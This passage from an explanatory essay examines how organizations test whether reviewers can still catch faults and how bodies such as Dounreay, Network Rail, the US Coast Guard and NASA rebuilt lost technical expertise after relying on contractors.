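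The problem persisted after the TSA redesigned its tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a later report with the same main title, compared about 15,600 tests that headquarters and local teams ran over 18 months using the same scenarios. For checked baggage, the two teams' results were close enough to meet the TSA's standard. At passenger checkpoints, headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, each time by more than the standard allowed. At one airport, GAO's auditors saw the official in charge of local testing standing at the checkpoint during a test, which may help explain the gap. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often recognized a test because officials used the same bag every time.

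A separate TSA office kept its tests more secret. It told the airport's security director only shortly before a test, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word would spread.

Covert tests can also miss threats that the testers don't try. In 2017 only one of the 30 scenarios in the TSA's regular program used the faster lanes for preapproved passengers, although the agency's risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through those lanes.

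The government keeps the detection rates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap between local and headquarters tests was. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited an unnamed source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time in one set of tests. That figure doesn't show how often the screeners were at fault. The Washington Times (2015) reported that after tests at eight airports in 2015, investigators blamed technology and procedures as well as human error. An agency has to know which of these failed before it can decide whether to retrain people or replace machines, but GAO had found in 2008 that the TSA did not systematically record why tests failed.

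### Easy tests for firearms examiners

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets to judge whether the same gun fired them. Accredited laboratories have to test their examiners regularly, and the error rate on these tests is usually 1 percent or less. Scurich and Albright doubt that such low error rates show much about real cases, because many of the tests are easy. The president of Collaborative Testing Services, a major supplier of the tests, has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

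One of the company's tests in 2023 had very different results. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. Three of the bullets had come from one other gun, and the fourth from an obviously different type of gun.

| Examiners' answer | Three difficult bullets | One easy bullet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same gun (wrong) | 19% | 0.4% |
| Different gun (right) | 32% | 98% |
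| Inconclusive | 48% | 1% |

A test using only easy bullets would have made the examiners look almost perfect. The error rate also depends on how inconclusive answers are scored. On the difficult bullets, wrong answers made up 19 percent of all answers and 37 percent of the definite ones. A laboratory that left out inconclusive answers would therefore report an error rate almost twice as high as one that included them but didn't count them as errors.

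The examiners' professional association investigated and ruled out mixed-up samples. Some examiners had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results. Others had treated a lack of clear differences as proof of a match. A weak design reviewer might make the same mistake by approving a calculation because nothing in it looks wrong. Scurich and Albright think the association paid too little attention to flaws in the tests. They compare a proficiency test to checking a measuring instrument, where passing doesn't guarantee accurate results in the field but failing undermines any claim to accuracy.

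Most forensic proficiency tests are "open", meaning that examiners know they are taking one. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that the packaging and paperwork in open tests differ from those in real cases, and that examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests, in which examiners receive fake evidence as part of their normal work.

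The Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over from a crime laboratory with a notorious record, now runs blind tests alongside open ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center introduced them in six areas, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Staff first studied how each section receives evidence so that the fake cases would resemble real ones. Because a fake case goes through the whole laboratory, it can also expose mistakes in handling and record-keeping.

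The bridge agency could commission a design with known faults from another firm and send it through the usual channels. The design would need to come with the normal forms, deadlines and level of detail, because reviewers who suspected a test might read more carefully. A second test, which the reviewers knew about, would show what they can do at their best. Comparing the two results would help the agency tell a lack of skill from a lack of care, which the investigators of the Nimrod accident could not easily do.

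### What British nuclear inspectors ask

British nuclear regulation relies more on records and questioning. Each licensed company keeps a *nuclear baseline*, a register that lists the posts that can affect nuclear safety and the skills and number of people each requires. According to the Safety Directors Forum's industry guide, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the register should describe a fully capable organization, not the minimum staff needed to shut a plant down safely.

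The company then compares its actual staff with the register and looks for vulnerabilities, such as a vacancy, an expected retirement, or a skill that only one person has. ONR also expects it to consider how it would cope with losing a specialist contractor. If the bridge agency had only one engineer who understood flood calculations and she planned to retire in two years, the agency would find the problem through this assessment while she could still train a successor.

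A fixed register can also expose gradual losses. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) warns against "salami slicing", in which a company splits a major change into small ones and judges each separately. At the bridge agency, comparing current staff with the original register after ten years would show 23 of 40 posts empty.

The register is less helpful if the agency refills every post with people who have never designed a bridge. ONR does not normally treat replacing one postholder with another as an organizational change, and covers the newcomer's competence under separate rules on training and qualifications. ONR's *LC 36*, a 2026 guide for inspectors, says they should confirm that people can realistically do their jobs to the required standard, because "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient".

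Performance indicators have a similar weakness. The Safety Directors Forum suggests 38 of them, most of which count people, posts, paperwork or incidents. They include vacancies, staff with less than a year or two in their role, and skills held by only one person. These would have given the bridge agency an early warning of its staffing problem. One indicator, the amount of work that is unsatisfactory or has to be redone, comes closer to measuring quality. But like the fault count, it falls when reviewers stop sending bad work back.

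Inspectors can learn more by asking a company to explain its decisions. ONR lists several things that a licensee should be able to do:

- explain how it derived the specification for a contractor's work
- show how it judged the technical quality of the bids, and why it chose that contractor
- explain how it evaluated the finished work and decided it was good enough
- lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator.

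At the bridge agency, an outside examiner might ask an engineer why the specification assumes a certain flood level, and what would happen if the river rose a meter higher. An engineer who understands the figure could describe the river records behind it and answer both questions, but one who had copied it from the contractor would probably struggle with the second. The contractor's staff should stay silent, or the examiner may end up testing them instead.

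ONR also tells inspectors to look for unsafe or poor work by contractors and to ask whether the licensee has identified the problem. This is similar to a seeded-fault test, but it uses problems that already exist.

ONR's inspectors ask the board, managers and ordinary staff some of the same questions, including whether there are signs that safety is gradually getting worse. The answers could reveal a warning that staff had raised but the board had never heard or understood.

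These guides describe what inspectors should look for, but they don't measure how often the questions expose a company that has lost its competence. Questioning also depends on the regulator having its own specialists. And a company can rehearse, so an examiner who asks the same questions every year may learn only whether it has prepared its answers.

### Working without the contractor or the tool

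The bridge agency could give each reviewer an old design problem, ask her to work out the foundations without help, and have an outside engineer compare her solution with a correct one. Repeating the test every year or two would show whether her performance was declining. If she also predicted her score each time, the agency could see whether she had noticed any decline.

A study of airline pilots suggests what such a test should cover. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had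 failed. A test that covered only handling the controls would have missed much of the problem. Similarly, a bridge engineer may remember how to use a formula but forget how to tell when it doesn't apply.

An occasional test measures skill but gives engineers little practice. The agency could give them more practice by keeping some design work in-house. If it designed two small bridges a year with three engineers per bridge, each of its 17 engineers would get a turn about every three years. Recruits would learn by designing, and the agency would have its own costs and calculations to compare with the contractor's.

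The evidence that this preserves skill is indirect. Experience in the wartime shipyards suggests that regular practice matters. But the Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the tool was introduced. If the tool caused the drop in their detection rate, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss, but neither study tested whether a particular amount of unaided work preserves skill.

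The kind of work an agency keeps in-house probably matters as much as the amount. An agency that keeps only its simplest bridges will have little practice with difficult foundations and river crossings, where it most needs to challenge a contractor. Keeping a difficult project in-house is riskier and more expensive, and Kelman, who thinks buyers don't need to produce what they buy, would object that the agency was paying for work a specialist could do better.

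### What a test costs and how people beat it

A test can cost much less than the mistakes it reveals. The bridge agency turned down experienced reviewers who would have saved it a net $500,000 a year, because it still assumed a detection rate of 60 percent. Suppose an outside engineer charged $50,000 to plant 20 faults, and the agency's existing reviewers found only four. Managers would learn that the rate they had assumed was far too high. If they then hired the experienced reviewers, the net saving would cover the cost of the test in about five weeks.

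Having two people review every design would cost much more, but the agency could do this for one in ten, chosen at random rather than by the reviewers or the contractor.

People have a reason to make a test easier when their reputation or pay depends on the results. The TSA reported local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance, even though headquarters teams were finding lower rates. It also allowed screeners up to two practice runs before some parts of their annual exam, and pass rates rose in 2015. Officials said the old exam had caused unnecessary anxiety, which may be true, but higher scores after practice runs are not good evidence of better screening. Pass rates had also dipped in 2010, when TSA staff took over grading from an outside contractor and marked more strictly, so that drop may not reflect a change in the screeners' ability either.

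An agency can reduce this problem by having outsiders run some of the tests and comparing their results with its own, as the TSA did. It can also keep individual results out of pay decisions, so that reviewers have less to gain from a tip-off, though managers still need to know who requires training.

A test can turn into a document check too. The bridge agency might record that all its reviewers passed the annual test without asking how hard it was. Rae and Alexander's question about safety work can be applied here by asking whether the result would have been different if the reviewers had lost their skill. If almost everybody passes the test, the result may have been the same.

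Even a good test achieves little if nobody acts on the result. Inspector General John Roth told a House subcommittee that one round of failed covert tests had surprised neither him nor the TSA, because the agency's own tests had shown similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. In 2015 the TSA set up a formal process for fixing the weaknesses that its tests revealed. GAO found that by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine weaknesses its testers had submitted through this process. In some cases, the TSA had taken up to seven months to decide which office should deal with the problem.

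## How lost expertise has been recognized and rebuilt

The bridge agency can learn from a test that its reviewers now miss most faults, but it then has to find better reviewers. Several large organizations have had to rebuild expertise after years of relying on contractors. Most began only after an accident or a public failure, and how quickly they rebuilt it seems to have depended on whether people who still knew the work were available to hire.

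### The audit of Dounreay

Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, was a center for experimental reactors and nuclear fuel reprocessing. In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable there, and the area that handled nuclear fuel lost power for 16 hours. The government shut the plant, and regulators spent 19 days in June auditing it, according to Business Insurance (1998). The audit's terms of reference, printed in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1998), included "the effects of contractorisation".

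The regulators concluded that the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which operated the site, had weakened the site by losing experienced workers, using more contract staff and blurring responsibility for safety, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* adds that the regulators thought the management team was too weak to handle decommissioning. The chief inspector, Laurence Williams, called UKAEA "over-dependent" on contractors for key functions, according to The Independent, although he declared the site "currently safe". He and his colleagues made 143 recommendations.

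The regulators had known about some of this before anyone cut the cable. *Hazard alert at Dounreay in new safety scare* (Arthur, 1998) reports that one of their inspectors had written a report on the site's fuel reprocessing the previous year. The inspector described an "us and them" attitude between contractors and management, and listed the privatization of skills in handling radioactive waste among several failed strategies. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the regulator, said it had held the report back because UKAEA regarded some of the affected matters as commercially confidential.

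Two years after the audit, regulators had formally closed only nine of the 143 recommendations, as edie's *HSE/SEPA satisfied with progress at Dounreay* records. They had closed 89 by 2001 and the rest by April 2008, according to HSE's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site*, although some of the work was still unfinished.

UKAEA's own announcement, *DOUNREAY Praised For Implementing Nearly 143 Recommendations For Improvement*, says that its staff at the site grew from 817 to 1,158 in about three years, a 42 percent increase. Its yearly spending there rose from under £100 million to between £140 million and £150 million. Some of the extra money paid for new waste plants, so the cost of the expertise alone is unknown. UKAEA strengthened its own staff but kept using contractors, with about 1,000 still on the site at any one time. BBC News reported that Williams praised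 the progress but warned that decommissioning would depend on recruiting enough qualified people.

British regulators still check organizational capability at Dounreay. In May 2024 they examined whether another reorganization was affecting safety at the site (ONR, *Dounreay*, 2024), and in June 2026 they rated its organizational capability green (ONR, *Dounreay*, 2026). That rating describes a different company 28 years after the audit, so it cannot show that the original repair lasted. The inspections may be the more durable result, because a new loss of staff would now have to escape the notice of inspectors whose job includes looking for one.

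### Railtrack's cracked rails

Railtrack owned Britain's tracks, signals and bridges after the government privatized British Rail. It contracted out their maintenance in 1995, and the contractors received most of British Rail's engineering records. Railtrack kept few engineers because it expected the contractors to make most decisions and monitor themselves, according to Richard Hope, who interviewed a senior manager at Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, in 2004.

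Railtrack expected contractors to cut costs by 30 percent and wrote falling prices into the contracts, so the savings appeared on schedule. The contractors, who were losing money by 1997 or 1998, reduced the maintenance workforce from about 18,000 to about 12,000. The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) explains that Railtrack could not see clearly what work it was getting for its money and had no register of the condition of its tracks and structures.

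On October 17, 2000, a rail broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. The rail already had many fatigue cracks. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* reports that British Rail's research center had studied this kind of cracking in the 1970s, and that a letter of December 1999 had warned that Railtrack's track specification did not guard against it. The industry had planned to replace the rail, but the planned date was months after the crash, according to RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield*.

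Kemp also quotes what Railtrack staff told investigators. The manager responsible for quality standards in the area said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety," although his job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety. Another manager, whose title included the word "engineering", said he could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical.

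After the crash exposed a bad rail, Railtrack's response showed how little it knew about the rest of its rails. It imposed speed restrictions across the network and kept many of them too long, partly because it lacked knowledge of its track and partly because managers feared prosecution if another train crashed. With good records, it could have limited the restrictions to places where the rails were most likely to be cracked. Problems with the network caused 7.9 million minutes of delay in the last three months of 2000, compared with 3.4 million in the same months of 2001. The recovery program cost Railtrack £644 million, according to the Science Museum Group's *Railtrack Group PLC*, and within a year the company was insolvent.

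Lost expertise was only part of the problem. Kemp puts much of the blame on privatization, which split responsibility for trains and tracks among many companies. He thinks Railtrack's maintenance managers also lacked the money, machinery and influence to fix the rails.

### Bringing maintenance back in-house

Network Rail took over in October 2002. The following January, it decided to take back one maintenance contract from the company Amey, according to Harrison's *Network Rail takes direct control of maintenance work* (2003). In October 2003, it announced that it would take back all its maintenance contracts. By July 2004, about 16,000 staff, 600 depots and 11 training centers had transferred to Network Rail, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Network Rail takes over outsourced rail maintenance*.

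Network Rail could move this fast because the people who knew the track were still working on it. All but 14 of the 3,250 employees due to transfer from the contractor Jarvis came, so Network Rail did not have to assess thousands of strangers. It was still short of engineers, and it retrained people from other industries, such as highway engineering, because railway companies had been hiring from one another instead of training beginners.

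In the first area that Network Rail maintained directly, delays fell 38 percent in 24 weeks compared with the previous year, about twice the improvement elsewhere. Iain Coucher, the deputy chief executive who led the change, gave this figure and said that in-house maintenance did not explain all of the drop.

Coucher also described a different arrangement in East Anglia, where a contractor still inspected and repaired the track but Network Rail decided what to replace and which work to do first. He said this too was working very well. So taking back the decisions may have been enough to restore control of the work, much as Kelman's view of government buyers would suggest. Coucher's main reasons for employing the whole workforce were to standardize the work and cut its cost, which was 50 percent higher in real terms in 2003–04 than in 1995–96.

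Nobody can now settle the question by comparing in-house and private maintenance over several years, because Network Rail took back the remaining contracts only months after the first few. Opposition politicians had supported taking back the first few to allow that comparison, and in Hansard (2003) one of them objected when the rest followed. He also asked how the government could blame contractors who were doing the same work for Network Rail as they had for Railtrack. The East Anglian results suggest an answer, since the same kind of contractor could do better work for a client that knew what to ask for.

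Even after employing the workers, Network Rail did not fully understand its equipment. In February 2007 a train derailed at Grayrigg in northwest England after a missed track inspection. Investigators found that Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, inspect and maintain the bars that hold movable rails in position, according to SHP, a safety magazine. Restoring the network was also expensive. In 2004 the rail regulator expected yearly spending on operations, maintenance and renewal to still be about 30 percent above its pre-Hatfield level in 2008–09, partly to make up for years of underinvestment.

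### The Coast Guard takes back Deepwater

In 2002 the US Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to replace or modernize its ships and aircraft in a program called Deepwater. The Coast Guard knew it lacked the staff to manage so large a purchase, so it paid the company to be the *systems integrator*, responsible for choosing the ships and aircraft and making them work together. The Coast Guard set broad goals, such as intercepting illegal migrants, but could not reject individual parts of the company's plan, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009).

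One project lengthened 110-foot patrol boats by 13 feet. The converted boats' hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard took all eight out of service in November 2006, after spending about $95 million. A Lockheed engineer had already posted an online video of his complaints about the boats. In January 2007, the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that the Coast Guard's own engineers had also objected to the structure of a much larger ship, the National Security Cutter, before production began. The Coast Guard still had people who could judge a hull, but the contract and the Coast Guard's own managers had given them too little power over the design.

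In April 2007 the head of the Coast Guard acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on contractors and announced that it would become the integrator itself. The Coast Guard gave its engineering offices authority over technical standards and made its project managers responsible for results. It also began estimating the cost of each ship and aircraft itself.

Those estimates made the program look worse. The Coast Guard had been using a $24.2 billion total based on what the contractor expected to charge. By June 2009 it had revised the figures for seven types of ship and aircraft, raising their combined estimated cost from about $7.0 billion to $9.6 billion, or 39 percent. Part of the increase was real growth, including higher wages and material prices and $86 million to correct fatigue problems in the first three cutters. But part was spending that the old figure had left out, such as $124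 million for spare parts for a patrol aircraft. A manager who saw only the totals might have concluded that the contractor had been better at controlling costs.

The bridge agency should expect the same effect. If it replaced its weak reviewers and the detection rate rose from 20 to 60 percent, the reviewers would find 90 of 150 faults instead of 30. Managers who didn't know why the count had risen might blame the new reviewers for the increase.

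Better knowledge also saved the Coast Guard money. When it wrote its own requirements for the patrol aircraft, it found that the contractor had set a target for the planes to be available more of the time than Coast Guard standards required. Meeting that target would have raised maintenance costs for no benefit.

The Coast Guard rebuilt its workforce more slowly than it regained formal authority. In April 2009, two years after the announcement, it had filled 717 of its 855 acquisition posts. The vacancies included posts for systems engineers and contracting officers. About 170 contractors supported the office, some doing work the Coast Guard considered central to its own staff's role. The Coast Guard also borrowed expertise from the Navy and planned to have the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for ships, review a new patrol boat.

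Later audits suggest that the recovery was incomplete. As of January 2026, the Coast Guard had fully carried out only four of 26 GAO recommendations on staffing, readiness and acquisition, gCaptain reports. One of the open recommendations was to settle ship designs before committing to further construction. A GAO director told Congress that the service had not fully assessed its workforce needs, according to WorkBoat. These findings cover the whole Coast Guard, so they do not show whether its buyers have improved since 2007.

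### A new regulator for military aircraft

After the Nimrod Review, the British defence ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes safety rules for military aircraft and audits the organizations that fly and maintain them. The ministry also made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally answerable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. In 2015 the ministry placed the authority in a new Defence Safety Authority, which also covers ships, vehicles and nuclear safety.

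The best evidence that the system can detect a problem early is the RAF's decision in April 2014 to ground the gliders in which it trains teenage cadets, because of doubts about their airworthiness and maintenance records. No fatal crash had forced the decision. The repair was slow, and in March 2016 the ministry announced that it would give up most of its motor gliders instead of restoring them. The episode can also count against the new system, since the authority had existed for four years before the RAF grounded the gliders.

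Noticing a risk does not guarantee that anyone will pay to remove it. In July 2012 two RAF Tornado jets collided off Scotland, killing three people. Neither had a collision warning system, although the Ministry of Defence had been considering one for years. Fatal military accidents are too few, and their causes too varied, for anyone to judge from the accident record how much the Military Aviation Authority has improved safety.

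### 18F and the US Digital Service

The US government's digital teams grew out of the failed launch of HealthCare.gov. In 2014 the General Services Administration, which provides services to other agencies, started a software group called 18F, and the White House started the US Digital Service. Both recruited engineers and designers from private companies, usually for limited terms.

18F built software for agencies and also tried to teach them to buy it. *18F* (mgwalker, 2025), a blog post by a former member, describes how the group built the first version of a system with an agency's staff and showed them new features every week or so. The agency's contracting officers joined in when they could. 18F then helped the agency write a contract for a private company to finish the job. By that stage, mgwalker argues, the agency's staff knew what good work looked like and could ask probing questions.

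This is a plausible way to rebuild judgment, because people learned from a working system before they had to evaluate bids. But the claim of success comes from someone who worked there and includes no measurements. 18F was also supposed to cover its costs by charging agencies, and its parent agency's inspector general reported in 2016 that 18F had lost more than $31 million since it opened.

The teams were easy to close or repurpose. In January 2025 President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it part of Elon Musk's campaign to cut spending. Twenty-one of its employees resigned together the following month. On March 1 the General Services Administration shut 18F, which it had judged non-critical. In December the government announced a Tech Force that was to recruit about 1,000 technologists for terms of around two years. As of 2026, neither team exists in its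 original form, and the new program depends on replacing most of its experts every few years. Agencies that worked with 18F may have kept some of what they learned, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

### NASA after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called for a technical authority independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The board predicted that the energy NASA brought to safety after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time" and asked for annual progress reports to Congress.

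NASA created such an authority and flew the shuttle another 22 times without a fatal accident before retiring it in 2011. That record is weak evidence of improvement. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 68 percent, or (111/113)<sup>22</sup>.

### What it took to start a repair

In all six cases, something went visibly wrong before the organization made major changes, but someone had already warned of a related problem.

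| Organization | What forced the repair | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| Dounreay | A cut power cable and the audit that followed | An inspector's report in 1997 |
| Railtrack | A fatal derailment | A letter about fatigue cracks in 1999 |
| Coast Guard | Failed boat conversions | Its engineers' objections to another ship |
| British military aviation | The loss of Nimrod XV230 | The airworthiness review of 1998 |
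| US digital services | The launch of HealthCare.gov | 18 documented warnings |
| NASA | The loss of Columbia | The shuttle assessment of 2000 |

Some of these warnings were about a particular defect rather than lost expertise. The letter to Railtrack, for example, was about a track specification. An organization with more engineers might have acted on it, but Railtrack's managers would not have learned from the letter that they needed more engineers.

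Outside auditors can act without waiting for an accident. In 1999, British nuclear inspectors examined two companies owned by British Energy, which planned to merge them. The inspectors looked at whether the companies were retaining their expertise and how they used contractors, and recommended ways to protect the companies' capability, according to HSE.

Cases in which an organization recognized the loss itself, before any failure, are harder to find. NASA decided in 1962 to build up its electronics expertise, but it had never had that expertise to lose, and it closed the resulting research center in 1970. Its 1999 decision to stop cutting shuttle staff came after a dangerous launch. The glider decision is a closer match, but it concerned aircraft maintenance rather than a buyer's ability to judge contractors, and it relied on a system that the ministry had built after a disaster.

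None of these is a clear case of a buyer that noticed its loss before anything went wrong and then rebuilt the expertise. Such cases may be more common than they seem, since public inquiries usually follow disasters.

### Why rebuilding is slow

Hiring an expert, like buying a bridge design, requires someone to judge quality. Suppose 100 engineers apply to the bridge agency and 20 of them are strong reviewers. A panel of experienced engineers might shortlist 16 of the 20 strong applicants and 16 of the 80 weak ones, so half its shortlist would be strong. A panel that cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones would shortlist both groups at the same rate, so only a fifth of its shortlist would be strong. If each panel then hired ten people at random from its shortlist, the experienced panel would hire about five strong reviewers and the other about two.

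The agency can repeat the mistake, because the people it hires this year will sit on next year's hiring panel. Strong applicants may also prefer to work somewhere with colleagues they can learn from. And the agency has to pay them enough to leave a private firm, which is hard to justify to managers who can't tell a strong reviewer from a weak one.

An agency can avoid some of this by relying on the judgment of other organizations. Regulators decided when UKAEA had done enough at Dounreay, and the Navy helped the Coast Guard test its ships. The bridge agency could also test applicants by asking them to find deliberately planted faults. Even a panel with little expertise could mark their answers against the list of faults.

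Training also takes time. Network Rail could take on a workforce that already knew its track, but the Coast Guard had no similar group to absorb. The bridge agency might still rehire engineers who left for its contractor if it acts before they retire.
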